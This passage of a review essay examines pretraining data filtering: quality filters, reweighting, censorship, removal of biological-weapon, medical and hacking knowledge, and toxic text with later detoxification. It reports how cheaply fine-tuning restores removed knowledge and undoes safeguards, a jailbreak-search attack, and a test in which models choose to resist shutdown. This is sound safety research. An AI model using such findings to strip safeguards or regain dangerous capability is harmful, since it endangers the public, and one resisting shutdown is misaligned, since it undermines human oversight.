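*Repetition over Diversity* (2026) reports that German models did better after several passes over a small, strictly filtered corpus than after one pass over a larger, more loosely filtered one, at every model size and amount of training tested. German is a well-resourced language, however. For Romanian, *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) found that selecting educational pages substantially improved a Llama 2 model but left too little text to train a large model efficiently.

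Quality filters may also be less reliable in languages with less text. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) found that the particular documents in the reference set could strongly affect what the classifier approved. Varying the classifier's training sample changed the final language model's test scores more than varying the random elements of that model's training.

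Better average scores in German do not show how well a model handles Bavarian. *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms* (2026) tested dialects directly by training simple classifiers on a language model's internal representations of standard German, Italian or Arabic, then testing them on varieties such as Swiss German, Neapolitan and Moroccan Arabic. The classifiers' training data contained no dialect examples. The paper studied further training on altered text, not filtering, but the same test could compare models pretrained on differently filtered text.

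The effect of filtering on how models handle misspelled, unpunctuated or hastily typed prompts is mostly inferred. A model trained on tidy text plausibly handles untidy questions less well, which was Held's reason for including some low-quality documents in the Marin corpus. The results on tweets come closest to testing the idea, but predicting an informal tweet is a different task from answering an informal question. Alignment tuning on real users' messages might also make up for some of what a filter removed.

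Mohri and colleagues did not test their models on messy text, so they don't settle the matter either. Unfiltered training data might help more on such text because it contains more of it. Developers could check this when they choose a filter. The *Dolma* developers, for example, compared quality filters on texts that included African American tweets and posts from the forum 4chan.

### Rebalancing what remains

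Developers can sometimes correct a filter's side effects without putting the removed material back. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, a 2022 OpenAI post about an image generator, describes one such case, in which OpenAI removed violent and sexual images from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures before training. The filter removed about 5% of the dataset. Most of those images broke no rule, because OpenAI had set the filter to catch nearly all violent and sexual images.

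OpenAI then compared two smaller models, one trained on the filtered images and one on the full set. When prompted with "a ceo", the model trained on the full set produced more men than women, and the one trained on filtered images produced almost only men. Filtering had reduced the frequency of "woman" in the captions by 14% and of "man" by 6%. OpenAI suggested two causes: the original images may have shown women in sexual contexts more often, and the filter itself may have been biased.

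To correct the imbalance, OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the full dataset or the filtered one. Each remaining image then received the weight

P(full | image) / P(filtered | image).

An image that the classifier gave an 80% chance of coming from the full set counted four times as much in training (0.8/0.2). Such images resemble those that the filter removed most often. With the weights applied, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were each within 1% of their original values, and a model tuned with the weights behaved much more like the one trained on all the images.

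Reweighting restores the balance of the original data, including any bias in it. It also needs enough suitable examples to survive the filter. To return African American English from its share of FineWeb-Edu to its share of FineWeb, a developer would have to count each surviving document more than 30 times, far more than the few repetitions that usually do little harm. Many of those documents would be text that the detector had wrongly labeled as African American English. OpenAI remained concerned about its filter after using reweighting. The *DALL·E 3 System Card*, for a later model, again mentions both the depiction of women in image datasets and biases that the filtering classifier may have learned.

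### Filters as tools of censorship

OpenAI treated the loss of images of women as a fault to repair, but a developer could also remove a subject deliberately. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that alignment methods, in which they include pretraining filters, are also tools for censors. A keyword list can exclude mentions of a massacre as easily as it can exclude slurs, and a classifier can exclude a political viewpoint. Filtering before training is the hardest method for a censor to use, because it requires access to the whole training process and a lot of computing power, but it also has the deepest effect. A model can't report an event that is missing from its pretraining text unless later training or the user's prompt supplies the information.

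Ball and Hackemann give examples of both kinds of filter from China. They cite a 2024 *Financial Times* report that AI companies there remove "problematic" information and compile a blocklist of keywords that conflict with "core socialist values". The Communist Party's newspaper, the *People's Daily*, has worked on a "mainstream values corpus" of text that party leaders consider safe, which would serve as an allowlist. Censorship can also affect models whose developers don't want to censor. Western models avoid some topics when people write to them in simplified Chinese, which Ball and Hackemann attribute to the Chinese government's influence on the available text. Even developers who keep web pages by default can't train on pages that a censor removed before they were collected.

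One objection is that governments do not need these methods because they can ban a model, as China has done with Western ones. Another is that developers can publish the categories they exclude so that other people can contest them. Ball and Hackemann agree with much of the second objection. They do not want alignment research to stop, and they ask developers to release their policies and data, at least to independent auditors. For example, Dodge and colleagues could measure what C4's word list removed because the list was public.

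Stranisci and Hardmeier found that most developers do not release their filtering scripts. Publication is also an unlikely remedy where the state is the censor or where a company is not subject to disclosure laws. For such cases, Ball and Hackemann propose standard tests that detect suppressed information from a model's answers alone.

Outsiders can contest a published word list more easily than a published reference set, because anyone can read a list such as C4's and object to particular words. A reference set doesn't list what it excludes. Researchers needed hundreds of thousands of school newspaper articles to discover that GPT-3's reference set put rural schools at a disadvantage.

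## Removing dangerous knowledge before training

Deliberately removing a subject from training data can be a safety measure, though it can also be censorship, as Ball and Hackemann fear. Several developers have used blocklists to try to keep models from learning about biological weapons or hacking. Unlike general toxicity filters, which are meant to change how a model writes, these filters are meant to limit what it knows or can do. In published tests, they mostly weakened the targeted ability without much damage to other abilities. How long the effect lasts seems to depend largely on how easily someone else can get the missing data.

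Removing dangerous material before training matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can train them further and nobody can recall the copies. A model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests still has the knowledge needed to answer them. According to *Deep Ignorance*, a few hundred steps of further training are enough to undo most safeguards that developers add after pretraining. If a model never learned the dangerous material, an attacker has to train the model on it.

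### A blocklist for risky biology

*Deep Ignorance* describes the most thorough open test of this idea. Researchers at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The models differed only in their training text.

The researchers targeted the background science covered by WMDP-Bio, not instructions for making weapons. WMDP-Bio is a set of roughly 1,200 multiple-choice questions that specialists wrote on subjects such as viral genetics. The answers are not dangerous in themselves, but someone who wanted to cause harm would need this kind of knowledge.

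To build the blocklist, the researchers had a language model extract technical terms from 24,453 papers on these subjects. Almost 92% of web documents contained fewer than two of the roughly 6,000 terms and went straight into the training set. A small classifier, trained to distinguish the risky papers from general biology and other text, checked the rest. Running it took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

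The strong filter dropped every document with two or more listed terms. The weak filter did the same for the first 500 billion tokens, but used the classifier for the last 50 billion, when developers give more weight to scientific and other specialized text.

| Stage | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|
| First 500 billion tokens | Blocklist alone, 8.4% of documents removed | The same |
| Last 50 billion tokens | Blocklist, then classifier, 5.0% removed | Blocklist alone, 9.4% removed |

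Both filters worked. The filtered models scored at about chance on a version of WMDP-Bio that hides the answer options and measures which answer the model gives the highest probability. They did somewhat better when they were shown the options, perhaps because a model can learn general tricks for spotting a right answer. Scores on PIQA, HellaSwag and LAMBADA did not fall. Only the strong filter lowered MMLU scores, and the drop was small. The researchers had expected more damage from removing nearly a tenth of the documents, and they concluded that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much.

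### Why the removed papers need replacing

About half of what the blocklist flagged was harmless, and most of that was probably science. Deleting everything flagged would make a model worse at biology in general. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 documents are about biology and a blocklist removes 12 of them, 6 dangerous and 6 harmless. Biology then makes up 8 of the remaining 988 documents, or 0.8%. A perfect filter would remove only the 6 dangerous documents, leaving 14 of 994, or 1.4%.

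The loss would also make the experiment harder to interpret. A low score on WMDP-Bio could mean that the model lacks the risky knowledge, or just that it was trained on too little biology to understand the questions.

With the weak filter, the researchers therefore replaced the removed documents with ones that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared. These were the harmless documents most similar to the removed papers, so the share of scientific text stayed about the same. The model kept its MMLU score, which fits this explanation, although the weak filter also removed fewer documents.

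Documents enter the training data by default if the blocklist doesn't flag them. The classifier partly reverses this default for flagged documents, which stay out unless it clears them. This applies the more careful judgement to the documents where mistakes are most likely, and adds little computation because few documents need it.

### Resistance to later training

The researchers then trained the finished models on the papers that the filter was meant to exclude. After 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, the filtered models had improved on WMDP-Bio but were still noticeably worse than the unfiltered model. The researchers also tested circuit breaking, which alters a finished model to scramble its internal activity when it processes a forbidden subject. Circuit breaking lost its effect after far less training. Even training on harmless Wikipedia text undid it, but the same training did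 not change the filtered models' WMDP-Bio scores.

The researchers describe this as resistance rather than immunity. Anyone who can run 100 steps of training can probably run 10,000. The researchers expect good data to be harder to get than the extra training, since making the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000. Assembling truly dangerous material could take even more expertise.

Filtering did not stop the models from using information in a prompt. The researchers had Claude write 1,000 questions, each answerable from the abstract of one paper. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts, but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when given them. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented it from using the abstracts this way, but no combination of defenses worked against further training and supplied text together.

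This is a serious limitation for models that search the web. A developer needs another safeguard to stop such a model from using what it finds, and if that safeguard works, filtering may look unnecessary. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* argues that filtering still helps because a model without the knowledge has to look it up or reason at length, which gives a monitoring system much more to detect. This argument doesn't apply to open-weight models, which people can run without any monitor.

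*Deep Ignorance* suggests that a company could make use of this weakness if the model stays on its servers. The company could connect the filtered model to a database of dual-use research for trusted scientists and withhold the database from everyone else.

### Anthropic's choice of classifier

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe a similar experiment at Anthropic. They wanted to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and compared six ways of finding it:

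- Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model, with a written description of harmful content
- the same model with a description that stressed a different aspect
- a much smaller model, fine-tuned on labeled examples
- a comparison of two models, one of them familiar with harmful text, to see which predicts a document better
- a fastText classifier
- a list of the names of dangerous things, with a score for how densely they appear

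The researchers had no labeled web pages to test the classifiers on, so they had Claude write harmful and harmless documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best with an F1 score of 0.96, and the small fine-tuned model came second with 0.94. They used the small model because running the large one over a whole corpus would have cost too much.

Chen and colleagues also tried having the large model check what the small one flagged. The resulting language model did slightly better on weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered text, even though the extra check should have made the filter more accurate. They suspect this happened because real web pages differ too much from the documents Claude wrote.

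The small model's filter lowered accuracy on weapons questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed 2.9 of the 8.7 points above chance, or a third. Scores did not drop significantly on MMLU, on its chemistry and biology questions, or on prose and code. Mathematics scores rose at some levels of filter strictness and fell at others.

Unlike in many toxicity experiments, the filtered and unfiltered models trained on the same number of documents, because the filtered set came from a larger pool. A shortage of text therefore cannot explain the result. But the unfiltered model knew little about the subject, so it is hard to predict how much the same filter would limit a stronger model. Chen and colleagues left testing the filtered model's resistance to fine-tuning for later work.

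### Filtering single tokens

A filter that judges whole documents can't remove a single sentence about food poisoning from an article on hydroponic farming without discarding the entire article. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, researchers removed only the unwanted words. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they tested the method by trying to remove medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of biology, the most closely related field.

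Nobody had a large set of individually labeled tokens, so they made one:

1. They took a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of separate features, and had a model describe each feature in words. About 600 of the features concerned medicine.
2. They labeled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features.
3. They extended the label to neighboring tokens that activated at least one, so that it covered a whole phrase such as "insert the catheter" and not just the last word.
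4. They trained a small classifier on the results and used it to label the full corpus. The classifier reads the text on both sides of a token, since "virus" can belong to medicine or to computing.

They then used the labels to either mask or remove the medical tokens. With masking, the language model reads these tokens but does not learn to predict them. Removal also replaces them with a placeholder, so the model cannot read them. Masking keeps the surrounding text coherent, but the model may still learn something from the medical tokens.

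Token filtering preserved more useful knowledge than document filtering. At every level of strictness, it could keep as much medical knowledge out of a model while leaving the model better at predicting biology papers. This is because a token filter can remove a short medical passage without discarding a long harmless one along with it.

Filtering had a larger effect on larger models. The researchers trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and compared how much compute filtered and unfiltered models would need to predict medical text equally well. An unfiltered model would need about one seven-thousandth of the compute used by the largest model with token removal, and about one thirtieth of that used by the largest model with document filtering. The largest filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams. On open questions about health, those with token filtering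 answered correctly roughly a tenth as often as the unfiltered model. Their biology scores fell slightly.

Randomly flipping a small share of the labels made the filter much weaker. The researchers could make up for a poor classifier by removing text more aggressively and training a larger model, but this caused a greater loss of general ability.

### Teaching refusal without the knowledge

A developer may still want a model to decline questions about a subject absent from its training data, rather than make up an answer. Experiments with toxic text give reason to doubt that the model would decline, since models trained on less toxic text are worse at recognizing it.

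The token filtering study tested this by training its largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model and hardly ever refused ordinary ones. The model with masking refused slightly less often than the unfiltered model. Document filtering failed because the model refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

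They suggest that refusal is easier here because the model only has to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones, whereas an insult often consists of ordinary words that the model has seen in other settings. In a further test that supports this explanation, the filtered models could tell medical from non-medical text almost as well as the unfiltered one, but had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer who removed two subjects therefore probably could not teach the model to refuse one and discuss the other.

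### Protein models and an $80 repair

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) is less encouraging about how long such protection lasts. The study, from the UK AI Security Institute and several partners, concerns models that learn from sequences of amino acids rather than words. These models fill in missing amino acids, and scientists can use them to predict how a mutation will affect a protein. The developers of two well-known biological models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, had already left viral data out of the training set as a safeguard.

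The team trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters. Their widest filter removed all viral proteins and close relatives, 4.8% of the data. The narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, 0.11% of the data. The widest filter removed 42 times as many entries as the narrowest, but at 650 million parameters it raised the loss on viral proteins only 1.6 times as much.

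Filtering selectively weakened predictions about viral proteins, and did so more in larger models. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation between predicted and measured effects of viral mutations rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it. For non-viral proteins, the two gains were almost identical. Most of the loss was in predictions about retroviruses, the family that the unfiltered models predicted best. Several other families showed almost no loss, since filtering can't remove an ability that the model would not have gained anyway.

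Further training on the missing proteins restored the lost performance with little compute. The table shows what it took to match the unfiltered model at filling in amino acids, for the group of viral proteins that was slowest to recover. An exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ operations, and the last column compares the compute for this further training with that for the original training, using the 6*ND* rule.

| Parameters | Computing, exaFLOPs | Approximate cost | Share of original training |
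|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | $1 | 0.1–0.2% |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | $15 | 0.3–0.4% |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | $47–79 | 0.2–0.4% |

The price rises with model size and could become an obstacle for much larger models, but almost anyone can afford $79. That figure excludes the work of finding suitable data, which takes little effort because most protein sequences are public. Maiwald and colleagues stress that they measured prediction, not the ability to cause harm. They trained each model only once, and for less than a third as many steps as the model family's original developers did. Longer training would probably have widened the gap between filtered and unfiltered models.

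Other work on biological models supports this. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* reports that fine-tuning can quickly recover excluded knowledge in some cases, and that a filtered model may retain useful signals even without fine-tuning. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the AI policy research group GovAI, describes filtering as a way to slow or deter misuse, rather than block it, when both the data and the model are public. It adds that fine-tuning has historically taken time and skill, but AI agents that write code may reduce the need for both.

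### Hacking skill in Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, applied a blocklist to a far more capable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores from the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained with the hacking-related data solved 90.5% of the tasks, while the release version, trained without it, solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%.

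The cut doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model kept about five sixths of the improvement over Kimi K3, so it is much better at hacking than the model it replaced. Moonshot wanted only to avoid extending what freely available models can do. By its own count, a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7%, compared with 81% for the released model.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training on top. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the company removed security data from two later stages: mid-training, which continues next-token prediction on more specialized text, and reinforcement learning on practice tasks. It kept general coding tasks. Because the data was removed only after Kimi K3's first pretraining, this was not strictly a test of pretraining data, and the model presumably kept whatever it had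 already learned about security.

### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement about durability comes from what filtering is compared with. *Deep Ignorance* finds it more than ten times as resistant as other safeguards, while Maiwald and colleagues consider it weak relative to an attacker's budget. They estimate that a single training run like those in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50 in computing. Such a run left the models somewhat short of full recovery, but continuing it would still be cheap.

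Measured in tokens, the protein models were no easier to repair than the *Deep Ignorance* models, which 305 million tokens failed to restore fully. At 3 billion parameters, 14 to 24 exaFLOPs correspond to roughly 0.8 to 1.3 billion tokens, though the comparison is rough because a protein token is hardly equivalent to an English one. The practical difference is that viral sequences are in public databases, whereas assembling a good collection of papers on dangerous biology takes expert work. Maiwald and colleagues therefore recommend controlling access to the data or to the models as well.

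How well filtering works also depends on the type of ability. *Deep Ignorance* speculates that it works on scientific facts because each fact is precise and appears in only a few documents. Viral proteins are similarly separate from the rest of the data. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some viral families, performance on the others hardly changed. Hacking relies on a general understanding of how programs work, which a model can get from almost any large collection of code. Security data may add the last part of the skill, which would explain Kimi's modest drop. The drop is equally consistent with the filter having been applied too late, and Moonshot's figures don't show which explanation is correct.

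It is also unclear whether larger models will be harder to repair. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, larger models needed a smaller share of their original training to recover, while larger protein models tended to need a larger share. The designs differ, since all the protein models trained on the same number of tokens, while the larger language models trained on more. In both studies, filtering opened a wider gap in larger models, at least up to a few billion parameters. The token-filtering researchers warn that this trend could reverse if very capable models can learn a subject from the few passages the filter misses.

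### What an allowlist would add

None of these projects tested an allowlist. An allowlist might exclude dangerous documents that the *Deep Ignorance* blocklist missed because they use unusual terms, are in another language or concern a threat that nobody had considered. That blocklist caught nearly all the dangerous documents in tests, so the gain might be small for the kinds of text the tests covered, and it is unknown for other kinds.

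An allowlist would add much less where a dangerous ability comes from many harmless documents. A curator who judges pages one at a time would approve a programming textbook, an operating system manual and a discussion of an old bug, but a model could still combine what they teach. The protein models are a small example of this. The filtered models had seen no viral proteins, yet their predictions about viral mutations improved with size, and the improvement was 36% as large as the unfiltered models'. Further training on non-viral experiments alone recovered part of the remaining loss, although the same training helped the unfiltered model more.

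A strict allowlist could still prevent the combination by chance, if it happened to leave out one of the parts. Suppose that an ability requires three facts, that each fact appears on *n* harmless pages, and that the allowlist keeps a random tenth of all harmless pages. The chance that every fact survives on at least one page is

(1 − 0.9ⁿ)³.

With 5 pages per fact, the chance is about 7%, and it rises to 98% with 50 pages. Real allowlists do not choose pages at random, and a model may need to see a fact several times to learn it. But the calculation suggests that strictness protects only against abilities that depend on rare facts, and that it removes harmless rare facts at the same rate. A blocklist that deleted nine tenths of these pages at random would give the same protection, so the benefit would come from strictness and not from excluding pages by default.

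An allowlist could remove more dangerous knowledge if it approved text for its relevance to a purpose, as in Casper's passive scoping. A model that answers questions about train times doesn't need programming textbooks, so its developer could leave out the programming knowledge that hacking requires, along with most other unrelated text. Moonshot couldn't do this because it was building a model to write code. An allowlist that approves text on other grounds, such as an open license, doesn't provide this protection.

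Allowlists may suit specialized biological models best. Leaving out viral proteins did almost no harm to predictions about other proteins, so the developer of a model for plant enzymes could probably approve only the protein families it needs. This would also exclude dangerous families that nobody had thought to put on a blocklist. An attacker could still train the model on public sequences from those families, and the protein study gives no evidence that an allowlist would make this much more expensive.

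## Toxic training data, recognition of harm and later detoxification

Filtering can keep a model from learning dangerous biology by withholding particular facts, but a model can assemble insults from ordinary words. Some researchers therefore argue that a model should see harmful language during pretraining, so that it learns to recognize such language and later tuning can suppress it. The main evidence comes from *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, a Harvard study that added abusive forum posts to the training data of small models. At first these models produced more toxic text than models trained on cleaner data, but after steering or preference tuning they produced less.

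The study builds on Longpre and colleagues' finding that toxicity filtering reduced both a model's toxic output and its ability to identify toxicity. Because few people use a base model directly, the Harvard researchers asked which training data gives the best model after alignment tuning.

### Why a rare concept may be hard to suppress

Each layer of a language model turns text into a list of numbers called activations, which mark a point in a space with many dimensions. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in that space. If toxicity has a direction, a developer can push the activations the opposite way while the model generates text. This method, called activation steering, leaves the model's parameters unchanged.

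According to the superposition hypothesis, when a model has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, several concepts share directions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, explains that rare concepts are well suited to sharing because they seldom occur together and so seldom interfere. But sharing makes steering harder, because if the direction for toxicity lies close to the direction for, say, medical vocabulary, pushing against one also disturbs the other.

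The Harvard researchers call this overlap entanglement. If *v*ᵢ is the direction of concept *i*, scaled to length 1, the entanglement of *i* is

*E*ᵢ = max |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ|, taken over every other concept *j*.

The product *v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ is the cosine of the angle between two directions. It is 0 if they are at right angles, 1 if identical and −1 if opposite. The formula ignores the sign because opposite directions interfere just as much as identical ones. With an overlap of 0.8, moving the activations 10 units against toxicity also moves them 8 units along the other concept's direction, compared with only 2 units for an overlap of 0.2.

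Some entanglement is unavoidable. When *N* concepts share *M* dimensions and *N* is larger than *M*, at least one concept must have an entanglement of

√((*N* − *M*) / ((*N* − 1)*M*)) or more.

To test whether rarity increases entanglement, the researchers trained networks with only four dimensions on artificial sequences. Three generators each cycled through the same four symbols in a different way, which gave the networks 12 patterns to represent. The formula gives a minimum entanglement of 0.43 for this case, but the common patterns averaged about 0.8. They then made one generator's sequences rare to varying degrees and trained ten networks on each mixture. The rare patterns were more entangled than the others, and the difference shrank as their share of the data grew.

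Studies of real language models support parts of this account. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) found that models were more likely to represent a factual relation, such as that between countries and capitals, linearly if the paired terms often appeared together in the pretraining data. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) measured how easily a linear method could read 24 families of concepts in five models. These measurements predicted how well steering worked, with correlations between 0.86 and 0.91. Neither study varied the amount of toxic text in the training data.

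*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, still calls superposition a hypothesis for large language models. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, but this also happens in models with enough dimensions to represent each concept separately. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that nobody has measured how much a shortage of dimensions contributes to this in trained models.

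### Adding 4chan to the training data

For the main experiment, the Harvard researchers trained models of the Olmo-1B design, which has about 1 billion parameters. They added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, to a fixed amount of C4 text, so a shortage of clean text cannot explain the results. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of 5 percentage points, and the training sets ranged from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. The researchers trained two models on each mixture.

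They first checked how well the models represented toxicity. Each model has 384 attention heads, small components that combine information from different words. For each head, they trained a probe, a simple linear classifier that predicts from the head's activations whether a sentence is toxic. The sentences came from Toxigen, the collection of subtle slights that Longpre and colleagues also used. The probes' average accuracy was about 1 percentage point higher with 25% 4chan text than with none. More heads also had highly accurate probes, which matters more because steering changes only the heads with the most accurate probes.

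They then compared ways of making the models less toxic. Steering shifted the activations of 30 heads at one of three strengths. Supervised fine-tuning trained the models on example answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trained them on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely. Each model continued 3,000 prompts from Toxigen and 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings that tend to draw out toxic text. Perspective API scored the toxicity of the continuations from 0 to 100. Lower is better for every measure in the table, and the loss is measured on ordinary web text.

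| Treatment | Toxigen, clean / 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, clean / 10% 4chan | Loss, clean / 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 / 49.5 | 31.2 / 46.1 | 2.60 / 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 / 29.1 | 31.0 / 24.8 | 2.62 / 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 / 16.3 | 24.8 / 20.1 | 2.63 / 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 / 8.2 | 20.4 / 14.3 | 2.72 / 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 / 2.6 | 13.3 / 7.1 | 2.88 / 3.23 |
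| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 / 37.6 | 28.0 / 25.8 | 2.68 / 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 / 27.5 | 29.7 / 13.0 | 2.71 / 2.73 |

Before detoxification, the model trained with 4chan text was more toxic than the one trained without it on both sets of prompts, but it was less toxic after every treatment. Adding 4chan text did little harm to general ability. At equal numbers of training tokens, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing would score 25%, rose from 31.2% with no 4chan text to 32.8% with 20% 4chan text.

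Under steering, toxicity fell as the share of 4chan text rose to 10%, then increased at higher shares, though it stayed below the clean model's level. After fine-tuning or DPO, toxicity was lowest at a share of 10% or 15%, depending on the prompts. Entanglement alone does not explain why toxicity rose at higher shares, since more examples should keep making it easier to isolate. Perhaps the model's stronger tendency to write abuse eventually outweighs that benefit.

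The researchers also attacked the models with an algorithm that searches for text that makes a model comply when added to a harmful request. Without steering, the attack succeeded about 80% of the time on both models. With strong steering, it succeeded on 46% of 200 requests for the clean model and 38.5% for the 4chan model. The difference of 15 requests could be due to chance.

### Side effects and missing controls

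At the same strong setting, steering raised the 4chan model's loss by 0.61 and the clean model's by 0.28. If 4chan text makes toxicity less entangled, steering should instead have done less damage to the 4chan model's other abilities. However, the same setting may shift the two models by different amounts, so it is fairer to compare their toxicity at similar levels of loss.

By that measure, the 4chan model is clearly better on Toxigen. It scored 16.3 at a loss of 2.65 with weak steering, while the clean model scored 19.8 at a loss of 2.88 even with strong steering. On RealToxicityPrompts, the advantage disappears at higher steering strengths, where the 4chan model scored 14.3 at a loss of 2.85 and the clean model scored 13.3 at 2.88. The researchers had trained their probes on Toxigen sentences, which may help explain why steering worked so much better on that benchmark.

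The researchers also reported no entanglement measurements for the Olmo models. Higher probe accuracy means that toxicity is easier to detect in the activations, but it doesn't show that the toxicity direction is farther from the directions of unrelated concepts. The proposed mechanism is therefore plausible but untested in the Olmo models.

Ordinary tuning gave mixed results. After supervised fine-tuning, the 4chan model was only about 2 points less toxic than the clean one. The gap was larger after DPO, partly because DPO did little for the clean model, whose score on RealToxicityPrompts fell only from 31.2 to 29.7. The preference data covered answers to general instructions rather than toxicity specifically, and more targeted data might have narrowed the gap.

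Posts on 4chan are also shorter, more informal and more argumentative than C4 pages, and any of these differences might have made the models easier to influence. A comparison model trained on C4 and an equal amount of polite forum chat would have helped separate the effect of toxicity from the effects of style. The "clean" model was also trained on some toxic text, because some toxic pages remain in C4, so the experiment compares a small amount of toxic text with a large amount.

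It also does not compare an allowlist with a blocklist, since all the models trained on the same filtered web pages and only the amount of added toxic text changed.

### A larger test with text about AI

No one appears to have published a direct replication with larger models. The closest experiment is in *Alignment Pretraining*, which used models with 6.9 billion parameters and text about misaligned AI systems instead of abusive text. Besides filtering such text out, the researchers added synthetic documents in which an AI system makes a harmful choice. They tested the models with questions that offer an AI assistant a good and a bad course of action, such as accepting or resisting a shutdown. All the models then received the same fine-tuning and DPO. The table shows how often each chose the bad action.

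| Text about misaligned AI | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered out | 30.9% | 30.8% |
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| Extra text throughout training | 50.8% | 26.9% |
| Extra text in the last 9% of training | 67.2% | 44.6% |
| Extra text in the last 1% of training | 73.5% | 45.7% |

Like the 4chan posts, extra text throughout training made the base model worse and the tuned model better, and the researchers suggest that the same explanation may apply. But extra text added late left the tuned model worse than the unfiltered one. The late additions were about a tenth the size of the early one, so the difference could come from timing, amount or both.

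The filtered model's results are harder to reconcile with the claim that exposure helps, because it was trained on the least text about misaligned AI yet did better than the unfiltered model both before and after tuning. If these results hold up, removing bad examples and adding many more can both be better than leaving the usual amount. This conclusion is tentative because the researchers trained each model only once. The added documents also explained why the AI system had rejected the good action, so unlike a 4chan insult, they contained information about both choices.

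### Evidence for removing toxic text

Other studies support removal. In *IF-GUIDE* (2025), Coalson, Bae and colleagues trained four models of 160 million to 1 billion parameters for four passes over a billion tokens of web text. They compared filtering out toxic documents before training with applying DPO to a model trained on the unfiltered text. When filtering, they replaced the removed text with clean text. They then sampled 25 continuations of each prompt, took the highest toxicity score on a scale from 0 to 1, and averaged these scores across prompts. The table shows the results for one of their billion-parameter models, with perplexity as the measure of general ability.

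| Training | All prompts | Toxic prompts | Harmless prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 0.585 | 0.811 | 0.360 | 18.7 |
| Unfiltered, then DPO | 0.437 | 0.660 | 0.215 | 19.1 |
| Toxic documents removed | 0.375 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 18.6 |
| Toxic tokens penalized | 0.118 | 0.160 | 0.076 | 22.2 |
| Toxic tokens penalized, then DPO | 0.097 | 0.133 | 0.061 | 22.6 |

Filtering beat DPO on the full set of prompts for all four models, although DPO did better on harmless prompts for three of them. The same classifier filtered the data and scored the output, which favors filtering. More importantly, Coalson and colleagues did not apply DPO to the filtered models. Their results show that filtering can work better than tuning, but they don't test the Harvard study's implication that filtering makes later tuning less effective.

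Their own method, which gave the lowest toxicity of these options, keeps toxic text in the training data. It estimates which training tokens contribute most to toxic output and trains the model to assign those tokens lower probability. In a test on a 410-million-parameter model, adversarial prompts produced toxic text 22% of the time with this method, compared with 39% to 43% for the unfiltered model and its DPO version. This fits the idea that a model can learn what to avoid from abusive text. However, the method also made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

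*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) reports the effects of removing all the toxic sentences, 3.39% of the total, from a small training corpus. The resulting model had significantly less social bias and performed slightly worse. Removing the same number of harmless sentences, a control that most filtering studies lack, lowered performance equally but did not reduce bias as much, so the toxic sentences were a cause of the bias. The experiment covered only pretraining, so it can't show which model would have been better after alignment tuning.

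### Manners and facts

*Deep Ignorance* suggests a way to explain why training on toxic text can help even though filtering out dangerous biology also works. It speculates that a model has to understand harm in order to resist it only when the harm is a tendency, such as rudeness or a willingness to comply with harmful requests. A model can show such tendencies without precise knowledge.

Models don't always need exposure to a topic to recognize it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, models that had learned almost no medicine could still learn to refuse medical questions. A developer might therefore remove dangerous science from a corpus but leave in some abusive language.

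### Training on almost no harmful text

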